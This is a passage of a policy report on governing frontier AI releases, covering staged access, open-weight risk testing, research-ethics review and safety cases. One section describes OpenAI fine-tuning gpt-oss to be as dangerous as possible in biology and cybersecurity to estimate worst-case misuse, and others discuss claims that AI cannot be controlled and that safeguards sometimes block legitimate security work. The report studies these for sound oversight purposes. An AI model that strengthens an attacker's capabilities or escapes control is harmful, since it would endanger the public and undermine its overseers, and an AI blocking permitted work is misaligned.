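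Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Independence is the hardest part to copy from medicine. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers whom the developer picks may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering, and a board would remove that fear. The board would do even more good if it could also stop a release.

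Governments have so far asked for less. A US executive order from June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give federal agencies access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Amodei now wants a law that would let regulators block commercial releases and internal use (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the evaluators' access is more limited than promised because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can see most of the evidence would still be an improvement, even if they can't stop anything.

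### Testing open weights before release

Nobody can recall open weights, so a developer has to find out before release what the most capable attackers could do with them. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so testing gpt-oss only as released would not have shown the worst they could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning.

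For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and rewarded the model for doing them well while it browsed the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the results with other models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company rated below High in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model hadn't reached the High level. The company didn't release the versions it had trained to be dangerous.

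This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model whether it will help with a weapon. OpenAI had skill and computing power that few criminals have, so its failure to reach the threshold is evidence that most of them would fail too. But the test only shows what OpenAI could do in 2025. People can keep improving their training methods and connecting the same weights to better tools, and the developer can no longer respond. A cautious developer would leave a wide margin below the threshold to allow for this.

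The comparison with existing open models is a weaker reason for release. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but the slight increases add up. If ten successive releases each exceed the best earlier open model by 5%, the tenth is 63% more capable than the best open model before the first release. The comparison should therefore count only for models that are already below the fixed threshold.

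### The case against restricting access

Restricted access gives a few companies power over everyone else. When a developer chooses the customers for its strongest model, it also decides who gets a head start in business and security. Solaiman treats this concentration of power as a risk to weigh against misuse. The risk could become serious if developers kept their best models for themselves, since they would then have abilities that nobody else had and few people knew about.

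Closed models also get less scrutiny. A researcher with the weights can look inside a model, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later, while one who uses it through a website may find the developer has replaced it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends giving academics structured access under a standard protocol, so that their access doesn't depend on each company's preferences. It also warns that such programmes could deepen inequalities between research institutions if only the best-connected get in.

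Defenders raise the strongest practical objection to staged release. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Most of Project Glasswing's named partners are very large companies, but a regional hospital runs much of the same software with far fewer people to fix it.

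These objections are good reasons to restrict access more fairly, but weaker reasons to publish the weights of a model like Mythos. The hospital could download the weights, but so could the criminals who want to ransom its records, and they could attack on the first day while the hospital waits for its suppliers to write and install repairs. The argument for open weights is much stronger for models well below the thresholds, where there is little misuse to prevent.

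A developer can address part of the defenders' complaint by publishing its conditions for access, reserving places for hospitals, small suppliers and volunteer maintainers, and giving reasons when it turns someone down, as IBBIS does for the protein data. It should also set a date for reviewing each restriction. Otherwise a limit introduced for safety can easily stay in place because it has become profitable.

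## Judging harms to society that no participant can consent to

A developer that releases a model in stages decides for itself when to begin the next stage. Most of the people affected aren't its customers, and nobody has asked them. Under the Common Rule, American review boards are not supposed to consider this kind of harm to society, although an ethics committee might seem the natural body to speak for those people.

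### The long-range effects clause

Before approving a study, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable compared with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained. But under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

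The clause comes from the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, whose recommendations on review boards (Federal Register, 1978) contain almost the same sentence. The Commission added that such effects may matter when an institution decides whether it wants the research done there, and that the board may advise the institution. The regulation kept the prohibition but left out these additions. An institution's officials can still refuse a study that the board has approved, but the regulation doesn't require them to consider the study's effects on society.

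The Commission gave an example rather than a reason, but the example suggests it worried that a board could act as a censor by rejecting a study of welfare payments because it disliked the policies that might follow. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study of research on exposure to toxins, cites the clause in a similar dispute. A committee of the Massachusetts health department controlled access to the state's cancer registry, and the department might not welcome findings that obliged it to act.

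Boards are also poorly placed to forecast harms to society. *Beyond Research Ethics*, a paper on brain research and computing, points out that members base their decisions on what they already know, and that some consequences are unknown.

The clause does little damage when a study ends in a journal article that other people may or may not apply. It excludes much more when the research produces a system that the researchers themselves will put into wide use. Suppose a developer tests a tutoring chatbot on 500 pupils and plans to sell it to 50 million. The board can consider whether the 500 will fall behind in class, but not whether a generation taught this way will write worse. Yet it may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, so it can weigh the good the results might do in schools but not the harm.

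In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advised HHS, recommends that boards identify and reduce risks to people who aren't subjects, if those risks are more than minimal. As a precedent, it cites the US government's reparations to the infected partners and children of the men in the Tuskegee study. The committee mainly considered people close to the research, such as a vaccine volunteer's family, but it also included communities that a study's findings might stigmatise.

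SACHRP suggests judging such risks by their probability, their size, how foreseeable they are and how directly the research causes them. The worst harms from a general-purpose AI system could be large, but nobody knows their probability, few people can foresee them, and millions of users' choices come between the research and the result. A board that followed this advice would therefore protect the volunteer's family but ignore the 50 million pupils.

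### Whether releasing AI is an experiment on humanity

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". As Mollen summarises it, the signatories thought AI companies were racing to release systems whose consequences were unknowable, uncontrollable and potentially disastrous. They asked for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but the pause didn't happen.

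The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the ethical charge more explicit. He calls AI development an experiment on eight billion people, and argues that they can't consent to it because nobody can predict what the systems will do. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. Releasing a powerful AI system is an experiment.
2. Everyone is a subject of it.
3. Experiments on people require the subjects' informed consent.
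4. Nobody can give informed consent to effects that nobody can predict.

It would follow that such a release is wrong, however large its benefits.

In everyday speech, a release is an experiment if nobody knows how it will turn out. That is true of powerful AI and of most new technology. The Common Rule defines research more strictly, and under its definition a company that releases a chatbot to make money is doing research only in the parts of the release that it studies. The argument seems to use the everyday meaning to classify the release as an experiment, and the Common Rule's meaning to make consent compulsory.

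Few of the eight billion would be subjects under the usual definition, since the developer collects no information about most of them. There is some precedent for a broader definition. For trials that assign whole groups, such as villages, to a treatment, SACHRP recommended in 2016 that people exposed to the treatment should count as subjects even if nobody collects data from them. The label matters little, though, because people harmed by a release have the same complaint whether or not the developer was studying them.

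The consent requirement is the weakest part. Research ethics requires consent because subjects take on risks largely for other people's benefit. People who live beside a new airport do too, but no society gives each of them a veto. If everyone had a veto and one person in a million objected to a new technology, 8,000 people could each stop it. Such a veto would have stopped vaccines and electricity, and it would also block the release of a safer model to replace a dangerous one.

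Yampolskiy's point about prediction also needs some revision. Under the Common Rule, consent forms must warn people, when appropriate, that a procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Volunteers in the first trials of new drugs regularly accept such risks. But they can leave and they risk mainly their own lives, while bystanders to AI development were never asked and have no way to leave. A better objection is that people have had no chance to refuse, and this would hold even if the effects were predictable.

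In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy argues that the AI control problem can't be solved. He thinks we can at best make AI safer, never completely safe, and that this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* builds on his paper and concludes that safety research can't succeed.

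Even if Yampolskiy is right that perfect safety is impossible, a one in ten chance of disaster is far worse than one in ten million, and safety research may be able to change the odds. He could answer that any risk that never goes away will eventually lead to disaster. At 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster over 1,000 years is about 63%. That is a strong reason to keep reducing the yearly risk, but it applies to nuclear weapons as much as to AI.

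### Replies to the argument

According to Mollen, the philosopher Martin Peterson considers it essentially irrelevant whether a technology is a social experiment. One argument for this view is that danger to people is a reason to stop a release, and calling the release an experiment adds no further reason. This seems correct for judging whether a risk is acceptable, but the label is more useful after a release, because people who think of themselves as experimenting are more likely to decide in advance what they will measure and when they will stop.

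Delay can also harm people without their consent. If a model would help doctors catch cancers earlier, some patients will die during a pause they never agreed to. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the FDA to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. The activists had a good case because most of them were asking to take the risk themselves, whereas someone who wants early access to a powerful AI system is partly asking other people to take it. A developer may also be able to release a specialised medical tool while holding back the general system, so that patients lose little from the delay.

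These replies refute the claim that every release needs everyone's consent, but they don't show that a company may decide alone. The signatories of the 2023 letter had a point when they said that such decisions shouldn't rest with unelected technology executives.

### What could replace individual consent

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, developed the most detailed alternative. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for introducing an experimental technology, meaning one whose risks and benefits people can't yet know from experience. He adapted them from the principles of medical ethics, but replaced individual consent with conditions about information, democratic approval, influence and withdrawal. The table applies seven of the 16 to a frontier chatbot. The right-hand column is this report's judgment, not van de Poel's.

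| Condition | How a frontier chatbot does |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Partly met, since tests miss slow effects on society |
| Someone monitors the effects and can stop the experiment | Met for the service itself, but not for its wider effects |
| The experiment grows deliberately | Varies, and stages may be only days apart |
| Society avoids becoming locked in | Harder to meet as schools and firms come to depend on the system |
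| Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Mostly unmet |
| People can withdraw | Users can, but other people can't |
| Someone can reverse the harm or compensate for it | Seldom met |

Decisions about AI's harms to society have to rely mainly on democratic approval, because nobody can withdraw from a job market or an election that AI has changed. Medicine offers a small-scale model. American rules allow some trials on emergency patients who are unconscious and can't consent. Researchers must first publicly disclose the risks and consult the communities where the trial will take place, though those communities can't veto it.

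Some researchers want communities to have a standing role. *Supplementing the Traditional Institutional Review Board* proposes a community board alongside the ordinary review board for research on environmental health. Gray, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, suggests that researchers bring together everyone with a stake in a project to work out the risks and rewards and how to share them. This is feasible for a project like the ASL Citizen sign language videos, but it is hard to see who would take part for a general-purpose system.

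Whether a public vote approves a risk can depend on who takes part. In November 2016, residents of the Florida Keys voted on a company's plan to release genetically modified mosquitoes, which no resident could opt out of. Across the county, 58% were in favour, but in Key Haven, the suburb where the company planned to hold the trial, 65% were against. A majority had approved a risk that would have fallen mainly on a minority who rejected it. The vote wasn't binding, but the local authority dropped Key Haven as the site, and the company released the insects on other islands in 2021.

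With AI, the mismatch between the people represented and the people affected is much larger. An American legislature could approve a release on behalf of Americans, but most of the people it affects live elsewhere. Legislative approval is still better than approval by a company's board, since voters can at least replace the legislators.

### Why weighing risks against benefits breaks down

Even a legitimate body needs a way to decide. The obvious method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For a hypothetical model that would save 1,000 lives but might cause a disaster that kills 1 million, this means weighing the 1,000 lives saved against 1 million deaths multiplied by the probability of the disaster.

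| Chance of the disaster | Expected deaths | Net effect on lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 990 gained |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 gained |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | None |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 lost |

The answer depends almost entirely on the probability of a disaster, which has the least evidence behind it. The developer would need to see about 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the probability per release is below 0.1%. There have been far fewer, and each new model differs from the last in ways that affect the risk.

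Asking experts doesn't solve the problem, because a committee could reach either decision by choosing how to average their estimates. If one expert puts the probability at 0.001% and another at 1%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%, and the release is expected to cause about 4,000 more deaths than it prevents. But forecasters sometimes prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. That gives about 0.03%, and the release is then expected to prevent about 680 more deaths than it causes.

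Estimating the harm from delay has the same weakness. If the 1,000 lives are an annual figure, a year's delay for safety work would lose that many lives, but would be worth it if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Few people would claim to know the effect of a year's safety work that precisely.

The method fails when the possible loss has no clear limit. Suppose someone estimates that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-billion chance that a model causes extinction is then an expected loss of 10 million lives, which outweighs nearly any benefit. But an enthusiast can reply that the same model has a two-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction from some other cause. Neither has any evidence, so the result depends on who makes up the larger number.

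### Precaution, thresholds and reversibility

The precautionary principle avoids some of this arithmetic. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is sensible but leaves open how much precaution to take. Stronger versions would ban an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these forbid everything, because holding a technology back might also cause serious damage. Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety has this problem.

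Another approach is to set a maximum tolerable risk before considering the benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. This limit works for a chemical plant but would be absurd for AI. It would permit a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone, because the risk to each person would just meet the standard, even though the system would have about a 1% chance of ending humanity over a century.

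The executive also has a guideline that an accident killing 50 or more people should have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. If the tolerable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No developer could show that it met such a limit, because AI developers have no record comparable to the failure rates of pumps and valves that engineers use to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Company frameworks therefore set thresholds for what a model can do, which testers can at least measure.

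Judging whether a decision is reversible requires less knowledge than either approach. A committee may be able to tell which decisions it could take back even if it has no idea whether the chance of disaster is 0.001% or 1%. This helps with what Mollen describes as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape when people know least about its effects and hard to change by the time they understand them. Taking steps that can be undone lets people keep some control while they learn what the effects are.

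The test is hard to apply. A company can switch off a model within a day, but a hospital that has dismissed its medical secretaries can't rehire them that quickly. Decisions can also become irreversible without anyone noticing, as more people build their work around a system. Delay can do irreversible harm too, if people die because of it.

Reversibility seems the best place to start. A developer can reasonably take steps that it can undo, as long as someone is monitoring the effects. For steps it can't undo, such as publishing the weights of a model near a danger threshold, it should need outside approval and should have to show that the risk is low. This still requires judging probabilities, but it limits the hardest judgments to a small number of decisions.

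### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has run a working system for reviewing harms to society since 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review began with a large programme of grants for AI research, and deliberately covers what the Common Rule leaves out. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set it up, described the procedure in 2021:

1. Researchers apply for a grant and attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, with a plan for reducing each risk.
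2. Faculty from several disciplines read the statement.
3. If the panel has concerns, it discusses them with the researchers, who revise the plan.
4. The programme releases the money only after the researchers have completed the process.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of those surveyed were willing to go through it again.

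These results are encouraging, but only about two dozen researchers answered the survey, so the true share whose projects changed could be from 37% to 77%. They were also describing their own work, and nobody has shown that the changes prevented any harm. Researchers who depend on a university for grants may be reluctant to criticise its review. Every respondent was willing to return, which could even mean the panel asked for too little.

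The best part of the design is that, unlike a conference checklist, the statement comes while researchers can still change the project. The panel also gets its influence from money, so it needs no new law. A frontier developer could copy this by refusing computing time to a large project until a panel had approved the project's plan for reducing harm to society. Like any company committee, that panel would need outside members to be independent.

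### Other bodies that could decide

Some proposals would build on the committees that universities already have. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* proposes that ordinary review boards assess the social effects of portable brain scanners that use AI. In a 2024 article, Anaïs Resseguier and Fabienne Ufert argue that research ethics for AI is still at an early stage, and that committees could use the EU AI Act's categories of prohibited and high-risk uses to decide which projects need close review. These categories would give committees firmer guidance than general principles do, but they are less helpful for a general-purpose model, which can be put to many different uses.

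Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, prefers to model AI review on biosafety committees, which review work with altered genetic material. Her committee would match the level of review to a project's risk and borrow some features from the boards that review human and animal research. Biosafety is the better model for judging harms to society because its committees assess how dangerous the material is and how to contain it, even when no human subject is involved. This kind of review is already familiar in the United States, which had more than 1,300 biosafety committees in 2019, according to Jordan. A local committee could stop a university project, but it would have no authority over a company that chose not to set one up.

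The EU regulates some harms to society directly. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is nearly the reverse of the American clause. A model is presumed to be in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's AI Office checks the evidence and can run its own evaluations, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But providers don't need permission before a release, so the Commission will usually act after millions of people have the model.

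Audit laws depend on an independent firm to check a company's claims. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for annual audits that cover, among other things, how they handle risks to society. A platform that gets an unfavourable report must respond within a month, but the report doesn't force it offline. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 published audits. The law leaves employers considerable room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, so an audit law for AI developers should name the models it covers.

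The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see problems long before an annual auditor would, but each company still decides what to do about those problems. Evaluators could have more influence if they had a legal right to report directly to a regulator.

A stricter proposal is to require a safety case before a developer trains a model. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Operators have to convince the regulator that their operation is safe enough before they start.

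A safety case is harder to write for a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to argue from smaller models, and Mollen notes that researchers can't reliably predict when a larger model will gain new abilities, though they dispute whether those abilities really appear suddenly. A case written before training should therefore focus on what the developer can know in advance, such as how it will contain the model, which tests it will run during training and what results would make it stop. A second case, written before release, could cover what the finished model can do.

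Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a new model if its predecessors caused no disaster.

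| Body | Who decides | Main evidence | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society Review | A faculty panel | The researchers' own statement | No, but it can hold up a grant |
| AI research committee | Local experts and outside members | The research plan | Only at its own institution |
| EU systemic-risk rules | The European Commission | The developer's tests, and its own | Yes, usually afterwards |
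| Audit law | The company, after an auditor reports | Company records | Usually not |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Internal tests and documents | No |
| Safety case before training | A regulator, if a law creates one | The developer's argument and tests | Yes, and it can stop the training too |

Only the last of these would let an outside body refuse before the risk begins. It is also the easiest to abuse. A regulator could favour large companies that can afford lawyers, or block models for political reasons, as the Belmont Commission seems to have feared review boards would do with research. Its experts would often come from the industry. In a survey of 893 review board members at American universities, cited in the Massachusetts case study, 36% reported a relationship with industry in the previous year. Nearly a third of those who reported conflicts of interest had taken part in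 the affected reviews.

A regulator should therefore have to publish its reasons and let developers appeal, and it should have authority only over the most capable models. It still couldn't control developers abroad. If other countries would build the same system a few months later, refusing approval would delay it by little more than that. This makes agreements between governments important, but refusal can still be worthwhile in the meantime, because a few months can be enough to repair a weakness that many organisations share.

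### What the public wants

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain for a 2025 report, and 88% thought it important that governments or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Of the arrangements in the table, only the EU rules and a safety case backed by law would clearly provide that power.

Americans also seem willing to accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute found the same year that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and chose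 the survey questions, so its figure deserves more caution than Gallup's.

People can support a slower pace in a survey without thinking about what they would give up. None of these surveys told people that a delay might lead to 1,000 deaths, or asked what chance of a disaster they would accept to avoid the delay. A citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group hears from experts for several weekends before it votes, could ask those questions properly. Citizens are as qualified as any engineer to say what risks they would accept for a more capable chatbot, but most can't tell whether a safety filter will withstand an attack. Legislators could then set the level of risk and leave the regulator to judge whether a particular model meets it.
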